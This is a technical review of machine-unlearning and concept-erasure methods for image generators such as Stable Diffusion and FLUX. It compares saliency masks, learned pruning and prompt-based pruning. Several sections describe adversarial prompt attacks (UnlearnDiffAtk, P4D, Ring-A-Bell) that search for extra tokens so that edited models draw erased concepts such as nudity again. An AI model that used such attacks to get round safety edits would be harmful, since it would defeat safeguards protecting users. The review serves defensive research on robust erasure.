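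On Stable Diffusion, Fan and colleagues erased the ten Imagenette classes one at a time. SalUn averaged 99.82% unlearning accuracy, ESD 99.40% and Forget-Me-Not 42.54%. SalUn also had the best (lowest) average FID on the other classes, at 1.22, compared with 1.49 for ESD and 1.30 for Forget-Me-Not. ESD had a lower FID than SalUn for four of the ten erased classes, including tench and golf ball.

A lead of 0.42 points means little here, because ESD's score depends heavily on how researchers run it. After ESD had erased churches, the classifier still recognised 54.2% of the church images in Gandikota and colleagues' tests, but only 1.4% in Fan and colleagues' tests.

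To test nudity removal, Fan and colleagues generated images from the I2P prompts and counted exposed body parts with NudeNet. SalUn had the fewest detections in every category, and ESD came second. The I2P prompts don't include deliberate attempts to get around an edit.

### What the mask contributes

SalUn combines a mask, which selects the weights to update, with a loss that could suppress the concept even without the mask. Fan and colleagues suggest in a section subtitle that weight saliency is possibly all that unlearning needs, but testing the mask's contribution means keeping the loss the same and changing only which weights it may update.

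Fan and colleagues did this once for image generation, repeating the airplane experiment on the small diffusion model with a random mask in place of the salient one. When asked for an airplane, the resulting model produced noise, and its images of several other classes also got worse. The model retrained with the salient mask drew clean pictures of unrelated things. This suggests that the salient mask helps preserve image quality, but not that removal depends on it, because the model with the random mask also stopped drawing airplanes. The evidence is a few sample pictures for one class, with no scores.

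The appendix has numbers, but they compare the salient mask with no mask at all:

| Method | Gap at 10%, without → with mask | Gap at 50%, without → with mask |
|---|---|---|
| Random labelling | 7.15 → 1.15 | 6.65 → 2.65 |
| Fine-tuning | 3.78 → 2.37 | 6.79 → 3.99 |
| Influence unlearning | 4.06 → 3.57 | 5.36 → 4.94 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.12 → 4.06 | 7.15 → 5.16 |

(For random labelling at 50%, the appendix prints 4.95 because it repeats the accuracies from the 10% experiment. The 6.65 here is from the main results.)

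The mask helped every method, though it barely helped gradient ascent at 10%. About 96% of the large improvement for random labelling came from the membership inference measure, where the difference from the retrained model fell from 24.47 points to 1.51. On accuracy for the forgotten images, the difference was almost the same without the mask (2.37 points) as with it (2.39), but the model went from getting more of those images wrong than the retrained model did to getting fewer wrong.

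Two other explanations are possible. Freezing any half of the network limits how far training can change it, so freezing a random half might have helped too. In these classifier experiments, Fan and colleagues also tuned SalUn's share of salient weights in addition to the learning rate, so the masked version had an extra setting to adjust.

They also varied the share of weights updated in the diffusion model. Updating 90% of the weights made the model forget airplanes but worsened its images, while with only the top 10% by gradient updated, it kept generating airplanes. This is evidence against the idea that a concept sits in a few high-gradient weights, but it isn't decisive, because training moves weights only a little and zeroing the same 10% might have had a much larger effect.

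The best share of weights to update also varies with the task and the model. In the classifier experiments, Fan and colleagues found that updating fewer weights worked better when there was more data to forget. *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026) applied SalUn to generators that produce an image in a single pass. Updating half the weights made image quality collapse, so the researchers updated only the top 5%. The threshold may therefore mainly limit how much training can disturb the model. If it separated the weights that hold the concept from the rest, there would be no reason to update fewer weights when there is more data to forget.

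### Scissorhands: reinitialise, then repair

Even with a better mask, a model trained on random labels may still hold detailed information about the forgotten images under the wrong labels, because neural networks can memorise wrong labels. Wu and Harandi (2024) raised this objection to SalUn in *Scissorhands* and proposed destroying the selected weights before any retraining.

Scissorhands scores weights by connection sensitivity, which is the weight times its gradient and comes from Lee and colleagues' pruning method SNIP. It computes the score on the data to forget and replaces the highest-scoring weights with random numbers. The paper is unclear about how many weights to replace. It describes reinitialising the top $k$ per cent, but also reports that a larger $k$ means fewer reinitialised weights and recommends a $k$ of at least 0.9. The last two statements make sense if $k$ is the share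 of weights that Scissorhands keeps, in which case it reinitialises at most 10%.

The random values also damage the rest of the model, so a repair stage follows. It lowers the loss on the data to keep and raises the loss on the data to forget, with λ setting the balance:

$$L = \mathcal{L}(\theta; \mathcal{D}_r) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(\theta; \mathcal{D}_f)$$

Similar images can pull these two aims in opposite directions. Relearning the cats in the data to keep, for example, could also bring back the cats in the data to forget. Let $g_o$ be the gradient of the combined loss and $g_f$ the gradient of the loss on the data to forget. Training moves against $g_o$, so if $g_o \cdot g_f$ is positive, the step would also improve the model on the forgotten data. Scissorhands then subtracts the part of the gradient that causes this:

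$$g = g_o - \frac{g_o \cdot g_f}{g_f \cdot g_f}\,g_f$$

If $g_o = (3, 1)$ and $g_f = (2, 0)$, the fraction is 6/4, or 1.5, and the corrected gradient is $(0, 1)$. To a first approximation, the step does not change performance on the forgotten data.

Repair updates the whole network, including the weights that Scissorhands has just replaced. Setting the replaced weights to zero worked almost as well as setting them to random values, but setting them to one worked badly. When Wu and Harandi made the CIFAR-10 classifier forget 10% of its data, the average gap to retraining was 1.62 with uniform random values, 1.96 with zeros and 10.46 with ones. With uniform random values, removing the projection step raised the gap to 2.92. Their ablation study used the same score to select weights throughout, so it doesn't show whether reinitialising a random set of weights would have worked as well.

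In the same experiment, SalUn had a gap of 2.15, nearly twice the 1.15 reported in its own paper. Scissorhands' gap of 1.62 would have ranked second among the results in that paper. Scissorhands had a clearer lead on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes, where its gap was 4.11 and SalUn's was 10.45. SalUn did better on both datasets when the task was to forget half the data.

SalUn and Scissorhands differed most when Wu and Harandi trained the edited models on the forgotten images again. SalUn's model regained its original accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images after about 24 epochs, while Scissorhands' model had not regained it after 200. This supports the idea that SalUn leaves more information about the images in the model, but how much more is hard to tell because Wu and Harandi give no relearning time for a model that never saw them. Scissorhands may also overshoot. On CIFAR-100,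 its accuracy on the forgotten images was 68.76%, below the 75.13% of a model retrained without them, and this gap is itself a trace of the images.

SalUn and Scissorhands were much closer on Stable Diffusion. After erasing nudity with each method, Wu and Harandi generated 1,000 images from four explicit one-word prompts, and NudeNet found no exposed sensitive body parts for either method. On I2P, SalUn had fewer detections of female breasts and genitalia, and Scissorhands had fewer of feet. These counts are so low that the detector's mistakes affect them heavily. Wu and Harandi checked nine images that NudeNet had flagged for exposed female breasts, and seven were false alarms.

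Scissorhands damaged ordinary pictures less than SalUn did. On 30,000 everyday captions, it had a lower FID (19.45 against 25.06) and a higher CLIP similarity (30.73 against 28.91). However, Wu and Harandi list incomplete erasure among its limitations, along with the difficulty of balancing forgetting against image quality.

### Masks that change during training

SalUn computes its mask once, on the unedited model. As training changes the salient weights, the gradients of all the other weights change too, so the mask gradually goes out of date. *Sculpting Memory* (2025) makes this criticism, arguing that fixed masks adapt poorly when someone adds another concept to erase. Its method first accumulates gradients during a warm-up phase. Every few steps, it swaps some of the selected weights for the unselected ones with the highest accumulated gradients, keeping the mask the same size.

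*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) tests the idea more directly with SalUn++, a variant that recomputes the mask at every step. SalUn++ erased the target faster than a fixed mask and did less harm to nearby concepts. The paper's proposed method, which selects neurons with a score based on CLIP similarity, did better still on both counts. SalUn++ was mainly an intermediate step toward that method, but the comparison suggests that stale gradients are only part of the problem. The gradient of the noise-prediction error may also be a poor measure of whether a picture shows the concept.

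Another revision softens the sharp threshold, which treats a weight just above the median quite differently from one just below it. *WSS-CL* (2025), a method for image classifiers, passes the scores through a sigmoid, a smooth curve between 0 and 1, so that weights can be partly salient. Fan and colleagues had already tried a different softer version, in which they dropped the mask and penalised the total distance between new and original weights. This penalty cancels small changes and shrinks larger ones. This version's average gap was 2.19 at 10% and 4.30 at 50%, worse than ordinary SalUn both times.

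### Random masks in later tests

All these revisions assume that it matters which weights the mask selects. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, tested that assumption with the numerical comparison missing from SalUn's paper. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and used random labelling to make it forget each of the ten classes separately, with three random seeds per class. They changed only the mask, keeping the loss, learning rate and number of epochs the same.

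Every version reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero. Habbati and colleagues then took the features the network computes just before its final layer and averaged them over five images from each class, including the forgotten one. They assigned each new image to the class with the nearest average. If the forgotten class had been removed from the network's internal features, this method should have worked badly.

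| Weights updated | Forgotten-class images identified (%) |
|---|---|
| SalUn's salient half | 93.2 |
| A random half | 93.9 |
| The half with the largest squared gradients | 93.4 |
| All weights | 93.6 |
| None (retrained without the class) | 41.5 |
| None (untrained network) | 25.5 |

Statistical tests showed that the differences between the masks were within the five-percentage-point margin that Habbati and colleagues had set in advance. CIFAR-100 was less informative on this measure, because SalUn and the retrained model both scored 25.5%. Training a linear classifier on the features also revealed no meaningful difference between the masks on either dataset.

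Habbati and colleagues first attributed this to the location of the gradients. On CIFAR-10, about 92% of the squared gradient was in the last layers before they applied any mask, so every mask led to changes in the same region. They then froze the final block and the output layer and trained only the earlier quarter of the weights. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%. Training can evidently suppress a class from almost anywhere in the network, so successful suppression is not evidence that the mask found where the class is stored.

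They also argue that SalUn's masks are hardly specific to a class, but their evidence for this is weaker. The masks for two classes shared 57% of their weights, and two masks that each picked a random half of the weights would share about 50%. An overlap so close to chance could mean that the masks differ by class, or that the gradients are mostly noise. The comparison with random masks doesn't depend on how one interprets the overlap.

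These results are consistent with the sample pictures in SalUn's paper, because Fan and colleagues assessed the quality of generated images, while Habbati and colleagues measured what remained inside a classifier. Habbati and colleagues did not test diffusion models, and they state that their results don't challenge SalUn's performance on generation. A salient mask could still be better than a random one for keeping images clean, even if it removes no more of the concept.

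Research on language models also suggests that forgetting doesn't require any fixed set of parameters. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments on methods that restrict unlearning to selected parameters. According to the survey *SoK* (2025), they found that updating randomly selected regions worked equally well.

That seems to conflict with LACUNA, in which unlearning worked better when researchers knew the right weights. The two findings could both be true if editing many different sets of weights can hide knowledge from an ordinary question, but only editing the right set removes it. Boglioni and colleagues measured how well each method's changes distinguished the weights that stored the target facts from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method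 scored 0.515. MemFlex, which uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to edit, scored no better. The method that received the true locations scored 0.915 and leaked the fewest addresses when attacked with further training. For phone numbers and driving licence numbers, though, the best existing method resisted the same attack equally well.

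## Learning which weights to cut from an erasing loss

SalUn scores weights with one loss and erases the concept with another. In *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, Yang, Cao and Xu (2024) instead put a trainable switch on every weight and used the erasing loss to learn which switches to turn off, without a separate score. They arrived at this method by asking why a model that seems to have lost a concept after editing with ESD will draw it again when someone alters the prompt in the right way.

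### Neurons that switch back on

Yang and colleagues suspected that a small group of neurons drives each concept and that ESD only turns those neurons down. To find them, they compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a copy that ESD had edited. A neuron here is one channel of a convolutional layer, which has an activation at every position of the image grid. For channel $i$ of layer $\ell$ at denoising step $t$, the score is

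$$\rho = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert z^*_{\ell,i}(x_t,c,t)\rVert_1 - \lVert \tilde{z}_{\ell,i}(x_t,c,t)\rVert_1\right]$$

where $z^*$ holds the channel's activations in the original model, $\tilde{z}$ holds them in the edited one, $x_t$ is the noisy latent and $c$ is a prompt for the concept. The double bars add up absolute values. The five channels in each layer with the largest fall are the concept neurons. With 22 layers in the analysis, that makes 110 at each step.

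The next step was to attack the edited model. UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that searches for a few extra tokens to place before a prompt, supplied altered prompts $c_{\text{adv}}$ that made the model draw the erased concept. Yang and colleagues then measured how far each neuron's activations moved when the altered prompt replaced the ordinary one:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde{z}_{\ell,i}(x_t,c,t) - \tilde{z}_{\ell,i}(x_t,c_{\text{adv}},t)\rVert_1\right]$$

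They used 104 prompt pairs for nudity, 42 for Van Gogh and 39 for churches. Concept neurons moved more than the other neurons at every step checked. Heat maps for a few images showed concept neurons active in the original model, quiet after ESD, and active again under attack.

The heat maps fit the hypothesis well, but the scores are weaker evidence because both formulas use absolute amounts. Suppose one channel's activations add up to 100 before the edit and 90 after it, while another's fall from 5 to 0. The first channel scores 10 and the second scores 5, although ESD silenced only the second. Channels with large activations also tend to change more when the prompt changes, so some concept neurons may have a high δ only because their activations are large. Yang and colleagues treat the criterion as exploratory, noting that it may depend on which edited model they compare with and that five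 may not be the right number for every layer or concept. Later papers don't always use the term "concept neuron" in the same way. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, it refers to a single cross-attention weight.

Both formulas measure how strongly neurons respond to a concept. For nudity, Yang and colleagues also tested whether the model needs those neurons to produce it. After an ESD edit, they set the top concept neuron in each layer to zero. Under the UnlearnDiffAtk attack, this raised the erasure rate, the share of images in which a classifier does not find the concept, from 0.40 to 0.56. The neurons evidently matter, but the attack still produced nudity 44% of the time with them switched off, so it must have had other ways to do so. Some of these may have involved the other four concept neurons in each layer, which stayed on. Zeroing the neurons also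 made ordinary images worse, raising FID from 14.32 to 17.31, probably because the same neurons help to draw other things.

On ordinary prompts, zeroing the neurons raised ESD's erasure rate to 0.87, but the size of the improvement is unclear. The table for this experiment gives ESD's original rate as 0.60, while the main results give 0.80, so the gain was either 27 points or 7. The 0.60 may be a copying error, since it is UCE's score in the main results and the other ESD and P-ESD figures that appear in both places agree.

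### A switch on every weight

Yang and colleagues cut individual weights rather than whole neurons because a neuron can serve several concepts. Once a weight is cut, no signal passes through that connection, whatever the prompt. Fine-tuning only slightly changes the connection's strength, so an attacker can look for inputs that still use it.

The ideal mask $M$ is the pattern of zeros and ones that minimises the erasing loss while the original weights $\theta^*$ stay frozen:

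$$\min_{M\in\{0,1\}^p} \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*\odot M}(x_t,c,t) - y\rVert^2\right]$$

P-ESD uses ESD's loss, where the target $y$ is the prediction steered away from the concept. P-AC takes its target from Ablating Concepts (AC), a 2023 fine-tuning method that replaces the concept with a broader one. For example, to erase the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat, AC trains the model to treat "a cute little Grumpy Cat" as "a cute little cat".

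Trying every pattern of zeros and ones is impossible, so Yang and colleagues replaced each switch with a dial. Weight $j$ gets a trainable number $m_j$, and a sigmoid turns it into a value between 0 and 1:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa m_j}}$$

The steepness κ is 10 and every $m_j$ starts at 1, so each dial starts at 0.99995. P-ESD trains the dials for 250 steps and then rounds them, cutting each weight whose dial has fallen to 0.5 or below.

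The gradient that moves these dials is closely related to an older score. The network computes with $u_j = s_jw_j$, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_j} = w_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_j}\cdot\kappa s_j(1-s_j)$$

The last factor is always positive. At the start of training, $u_j$ is almost equal to $w_j$, so the rest is the weight times its gradient. This product is SNIP's connection sensitivity score with the sign kept. Gradient descent lowers a dial only if the product is positive, that is, if shrinking the weight would reduce the erasing loss.

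The sign changes which connection is chosen in the earlier example with three connections. If the gradients come from an erasing loss, the products are 0.09 for A, −0.06 for B and −0.40 for C. Connection sensitivity ignores the minus signs and ranks C first. A learned mask would turn down only A, because shrinking B or C would make the erasure worse. For the same reason, it would tend to keep a weight that suppresses the concept.

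Training also recalculates the gradient after every step, with all the other weights at their new settings. It can therefore turn down two redundant weights together, whereas a one-time score rates each with the other still in place. But training still follows the gradient, so it can miss a weight whose gradient is near zero.

Rounding can also introduce error, because training tunes a network whose dials can sit between 0 and 1, while the final model's dials are all exactly 0 or 1. At a steepness of 10, Yang and colleagues found most dials close to 0 or 1 by the end of training, so rounding changed little. At 5, training converged more slowly and the erasure rate for nudity under UnlearnDiffAtk was 0.59, compared with 0.86 at 10 and 0.89 at 15. FID rose with steepness, from 12.75 at 5 to 13.60 at 10 and 14.06 at 15.

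Nothing in this loss limits the number of cuts or protects other concepts. Even so, P-ESD cut only about 0.001% of the weights in each experiment. For nudity it cut 0.0012%, which would be roughly 10,000 of the U-Net's 860 million weights. ConceptPrune zeroes about a hundred times as many, and SalUn retrains about 40,000 times as many. Yang and colleagues followed ESD in choosing where to cut, masking only cross-attention weights for styles and only the other weights for nudity and objects. When they erased Van Gogh's style, most of the cuts were in the value matrices.

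P-ESD is therefore good evidence that removing very few weights can stop a model from drawing a concept on request, but much weaker evidence that the concept is stored in those weights. Drawing a nude figure may depend on millions of weights, and cutting 10,000 weights in the right places could block the signal that activates them. Yang and colleagues did not test this, but one could train a second mask that is barred from cutting the weights chosen by the first. If the second mask erased the concept equally well, the first set could not be the concept's only location.

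### Strong results for nudity and style, mixed results for objects

P-ESD and ESD use the same loss and edit the same types of layer, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of cutting weights instead of adjusting them. The same is true of P-AC and AC. P4D, the second attack in the table, also searches for extra tokens.

| Method | Nudity, ordinary prompts | Nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk | Nudity, P4D | Van Gogh, ordinary prompts | Van Gogh, UnlearnDiffAtk | Van Gogh, P4D |
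|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| AC | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| P-AC | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| ESD | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| P-ESD | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Cutting weights improved resistance to both attacks with either loss. The choice of loss also mattered, since P-AC resisted the nudity attacks no better than ordinary ESD. Even P-ESD produced nudity in 14% of cases under UnlearnDiffAtk.

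On the full I2P set, NudeNet counted 817 exposed body parts in images from the unedited model, 122 after ESD and 19 after P-ESD. For breasts and genitalia alone, the count fell from 343 to 21 with ESD and to 4 with P-ESD. Armpits, bellies and feet account for 81 of the 103 detections by which P-ESD's total is lower than ESD's. This could mean that the model draws people with more clothes on or that it draws fewer people, and the counts don't distinguish between the two. Ordinary pictures did not seem to get worse. P-ESD's FID after erasing nudity was 13.60, compared with 14.64 for the unedited model, and after erasing Van Gogh it was 15.08, almost the same as ESD's 15.01.

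The advantage was much smaller for objects. Yang and colleagues tested four Imagenette classes that are hard to erase, with 50 prompts for each, so a difference of 0.02 corresponds to one prompt.

| Object | UnlearnDiffAtk: UCE | ESD | P-ESD | P4D: UCE | ESD | P-ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tench | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Parachute | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
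| Church | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Garbage truck | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

P-ESD beat UCE in four of the eight comparisons and lost the other four. On average, UCE scored 0.84, P-ESD 0.82 and ESD 0.76. P-ESD left the model easier to attack than ESD did in two cases, parachutes under P4D and garbage trucks under UnlearnDiffAtk. Learning which weights to cut therefore adds little robustness when a developer wants to remove an object, and UCE needs no mask and takes under a minute. The learned mask is worthwhile for nudity and style, where UCE did very badly.

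Which method gave better image quality also varied with the object erased. P-ESD had a better FID than ESD after erasing garbage trucks (14.09 against 17.75), but a slightly worse one after erasing churches (16.72 against 16.07).

Yang and colleagues attribute the gains to concept neurons whose activations change less under attack. They found smaller changes in the P-ESD models than in the ESD models at each of the five denoising steps they compared. In a later workshop version with the same title, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the method as eliminating knowledge of the concept from the model. Resistance to the attacks doesn't establish that, because the attacks change only the prompt. A model whose knowledge was intact but inaccessible through text prompts would also resist them.

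### Sparsity without a target

Some of the benefit may come from having fewer connections, whichever ones they are. For nudity, Yang and colleagues compared P-ESD with two procedures that pick weights by magnitude. One removed the smallest 10% of all weights and then ran ESD on the rest, while the other ran ESD first and then removed the smallest 10%. Both did better than plain ESD on ordinary prompts and under attack, even though magnitude carries no information about nudity. P-ESD did best, and it cut only about one eight-thousandth as many weights.

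So the learned mask is far more efficient than indiscriminate pruning, but resistance to attack does not by itself show that a method has found the concept's weights. Yang and colleagues suggest that general pruning makes neurons across the whole network less sensitive, while P-ESD does so mainly for the erased concept. The comparison covered only erasure rates, and removing 10% of the weights may well have reduced image quality somewhat.

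*Empty SPACE* (2026) found a similar benefit on SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion. Its method, SPACE, adds to UCE's loss a penalty that pushes cross-attention weights towards zero. Without the penalty, the erasure was ineffective. Strengthening UCE's erasing term instead made the images gradually stop matching their prompts before the concept was properly erased.

### Masks for several concepts

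Developers usually want to remove more than one concept, and a mask for the second can interfere with the first. *Sculpting Memory* was designed to erase concepts one after another. Its mask, which swaps weights in and out during training, multiplies the gradients rather than the weights, so it controls which weights training can change but doesn't cut any. The loss redirects each concept to a broader class, such as tench to fish. Another term keeps the model close to a frozen copy saved after the previous erasure, to stop old concepts from coming back as new ones are erased.

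After the method erased all ten Imagenette classes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a classifier still recognised 8.4% of the images, compared with 17.5% when the mask was fixed. When the method erased three classes, the figures were 9.3% and 19.4%, so letting the mask change roughly halved the share of images recognised in both cases. After SalUn erased the ten classes, the classifier recognised 22.6% of the images. It recognised none after ESD-u erased them, but ESD-u generated only noisy backgrounds.

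The choice of layers mattered more than the share of weights in the mask. When the mask covered cross-attention, CLIP similarity stayed between 26.4 and 27.1 at all three sparsity levels tested. When it covered the whole U-Net, the classes disappeared almost completely, but CLIP similarity fell below 20 and the images no longer matched their prompts. The redirecting loss has the same weakness as SalUn's, since training can satisfy it by linking the word "tench" to some other fish. The paper leaves defences against attack for future work.

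Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Forget-It-All*, went back to cutting weights, without any training. They multiply Wanda's score by the cosine similarity between a weight's input and the output it feeds, so that a strong signal counts for less if it has little to do with the output. Like ConceptPrune, they then compare prompts with and without each concept, which gives one mask per concept. Cutting every weight that appears on any mask badly damaged the images, because some weights appeared on most masks. Deng and colleagues treat such weights as general-purpose and keep them. If there were ten concepts and the cutoff were half, a weight on five or more masks would stay.

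This worked well on Imagenette. With all ten classes erased at once and less than 0.3% of the weights cut, the classifier recognised 1.9% of the images, compared with 7.3% for ConceptPrune and 8.6% for UCE. CLIP similarity on everyday captions fell from 31.42 to 29.56. But the rule suits these ten classes because they have little in common. With ten closely related concepts, such as ten kinds of explicit image, the rule would keep the weights they share, which would be the ones most worth cutting. Deng and colleagues also report that removing hundreds of concepts requires more cuts and lowers image quality.

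### Learned masks in transformer generators

FLUX, a newer generator from 2024 with 12 billion weights, replaces the U-Net with a transformer. It predicts a velocity (the direction in which the latent should move on its way from noise to image) rather than noise. It also has no separate cross-attention layers, because text and image tokens pass through the same attention. According to *EraseAnything++* (2026), these differences are one reason methods designed for Stable Diffusion only partially remove concepts from FLUX.

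A learned mask doesn't depend on cross-attention, since it can cover any layer. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, cite Yang and colleagues as an inspiration and apply the idea to FLUX.1-schnell, a version that needs only a few steps per image. They changed the loss so that it looks only at the finished image. Let $\mathcal{F}_\theta(x_T,c)$ be the result of the whole generation process, starting from noise $x_T$ with prompt $c$, and let $\theta'$ be the original weights:

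$$L = \mathbb{E}_{c\in C_R}\left[\lVert \mathcal{F}_\theta(x_T,c)-\mathcal{F}_{\theta'}(x_T,\varnothing)\rVert^2\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{c\in C_N}\left[\lVert \mathcal{F}_\theta(x_T,c)-\mathcal{F}_{\theta'}(x_T,c)\rVert^2\right]$$

The first term pulls the image for each concept to remove, $C_R$, towards the one the original model generates from the same noise with an empty prompt. The second term keeps the images for neutral concepts, $C_N$, as they were; P-ESD's loss has no term for this. Computing the gradient requires backpropagating through every generation step. To save memory, the program stores only the result of each step and recomputes the rest as needed.

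Zhang and colleagues also switch off whole neurons, which Yang and colleagues had rejected because it harmed image quality. Zhang and colleagues do so because training a separate number for each of 12 billion weights would be impractical. On FLUX, image quality fell only slightly, perhaps because the second term of the loss discourages such damage. After they erased nudity, FID was 41.3, compared with 40.4 for the unedited model. These values come from 5,000 captions from a different dataset, so they can't be compared with the Stable Diffusion figures.

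| Test | Unedited FLUX: nudity (%) | ESD (%) | Learned mask (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 64 | 22 | 4 |
| I2P prompts | 30 | 23 | 9 |
| P4D | 47 | 36 | 19 |
| Ring-A-Bell, three versions | 79–83 | 45–59 | 12–19 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 9 | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The last three rows are attacks. MMA-Diffusion rarely worked even on the unedited model, so its failure on an edited model is weak evidence of robustness. The attack prompts also appear to have been ready-made rather than found by searching against the edited model, which would be a harder test. ESD uses a different loss, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the mask. Zhang and colleagues varied the layers, the prompts and β, but did not fine-tune the weights with their own loss for comparison.

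Results for other concepts varied by type. After erasure, an image-reading model still detected guns, knives or drugs in 43% of images. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small size of these objects. Characters such as Batman remained in 10% of images. Recognisable art styles fell to 1%, but unedited FLUX had produced them only 37% of the time, so there was less to remove.

The test of different layers is the most informative about where a concept is located in the model. Masking only attention layers left nudity in 34% of images. Masking only feed-forward layers left it in 58%, hardly fewer than the original 64%, and raised FID to 65.3. Masking only normalisation layers, which rescale activations between the other layers, left it in 28%. Masking feed-forward and normalisation layers together left it in 4%. Training could thus reduce nudity by masking different types of layer, but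 no single type was enough. All four runs used the same settings, and feed-forward masks might do better with their own. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that cutting only feed-forward weights, as ConceptPrune does in Stable Diffusion, would work on FLUX.

Few of the methods that followed in 2026 used a learned mask. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) treats a concept as a direction in the model's predicted velocity and needs no training. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) edits FLUX's embedding layers with an exact formula in a few seconds, and brought recognition of all ten Imagenette objects close to zero. It left pruning methods out of its FLUX comparison on the grounds that flow-matching models such as FLUX don't directly support them, although Zhang and colleagues had trained masks on FLUX the year before. No result yet shows how a learned mask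 and a closed-form edit compare on the same FLUX model under the same attack.

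## How ConceptPrune finds and zeroes weights by comparing prompts

In ConceptPrune, Chavhan and colleagues generate images from two sets of prompts, one that names the concept and one that doesn't, and record how active the feed-forward layers are for each set. They then zero the weights that carry the most signal for the first set, provided those weights carry less signal for the second. The method uses no erasing loss, gradients or training. Because it sets the chosen weights to exactly zero, ConceptPrune tests more directly than SalUn whether a model needs a small set of weights to draw a concept.

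### Matched prompts

The method uses pairs of prompts built from templates. Each kind of concept has two settings: $k$, the percentage of weights considered in each row of a matrix, and the number of denoising steps that contribute to the mask.

| Concept | Target prompt | Reference prompt | $k$ | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artist's style | a cat in the style of Van Gogh | a cat | 2% | 10 |
| Nudity | a photo of a naked person | a photo of a person | 1% | 9 |
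| Most objects | a parachute in a park | a park | 2% | 10 |
| Churches and garbage trucks | a church near a tree | a tree | 2% | 10 |
| Gender | a photo of a man | a photo of a woman | 5% | 20 |

The style template is filled in with 20 everyday subjects, such as dogs, chairs and bottles, and the object template with about ten settings, such as a beach or a street. The style template isolates its concept better. "A cat in the style of Van Gogh" and "a cat" should both produce a cat, so the two pictures differ mainly in style. The pictures for "a parachute in a park" and "a park" differ in the parachute, but also in whether they have a prominent object.

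The program runs the unedited model for 50 denoising steps on every prompt and resets the random seed each time, so both prompts in a pair start from the same noise. At the first step the two latents are identical, so any difference in activations comes from the text. The latents then diverge, and later differences in activations also reflect the different images being formed.

### From activations to a mask

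ConceptPrune cuts weights only in $W_2$, the second matrix of each feed-forward layer, so its scores depend on the activations $h$ that enter that matrix. At a given step, let $h_j(p, x)$ be the activation of neuron $j$ at image position $x$ for prompt $p$. The program combines the activations for all the target prompts $P^*$ into one norm per neuron:

$$n^*_j = \sqrt{\sum_{p \in P^*}\sum_x h_j(p,x)^2}$$

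The same sum over the reference prompts $P$ gives $n_j$. Multiplying each norm by the size of the weight gives two Wanda scores for the connection from neuron $j$ to output $i$:

$$S^*_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,n^*_j \qquad S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,n_j$$

A weight is "skilled" at that step if it meets two conditions:

1. $S^*_{ij}$ is among the top $k$% of scores in row $i$.
2. $S^*_{ij} > S_{ij}$.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, each row has between 1,280 and 5,120 weights, so when $k$ is 2%, roughly 26 to 102 weights per row meet the first condition.

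This gives a separate mask $M_t$ for each denoising step. ConceptPrune takes the union of the masks from the first $\hat{t}$ steps and zeroes every weight that appears in any of them:

$$\hat{W} = W \odot \neg\left(M_1 \lor M_2 \lor \dots \lor M_{\hat{t}}\right)$$

Here $\lor$ means "or", and $\neg$ swaps the ones and zeros. The pruned matrix then replaces the original at all 50 steps, including the about 40 steps whose activations were not used to select the weights to zero.

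### What the reference prompts can filter out

The size of the weight appears in both scores, so it cancels out of the second condition. For any weight that isn't already zero,

$$|W_{ij}|\,n^*_j > |W_{ij}|\,n_j \iff n^*_j > n_j$$

All of neuron $j$'s outgoing connections in that matrix therefore pass or fail the comparison with the reference prompts together. The choice among those connections depends on the first condition, which doesn't use the reference prompts.

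Any excess is enough, so a neuron whose norm rises from 1.00 to 1.01 passes just as easily as one whose norm rises from 1 to 6. For example, suppose we add two connections, D and E, to the earlier worked example and set $k$ to 40%. The two highest of the five target scores then meet the first condition.

| Connection | Weight | Target norm | Reference norm | Target score | Reference score | Result |
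|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Kept |
| B | −0.2 | 6 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.20 | Cut |
| C | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 1.25 | Kept |
| D | 0.02 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.002 | Kept |
| E | 1.1 | 1.01 | 1 | 1.11 | 1.10 | Cut |

B carries six times as much signal when the prompt names Van Gogh, so cutting it makes sense. E carries almost the same signal for a plain cat as for the Van Gogh prompt, and ConceptPrune cuts it mainly because its weight is large. D's neuron is 200 times as active for Van Gogh, but D's weight is too small for it to rank highly. Ranking the connections by the difference between their two scores would select B and D but not E.

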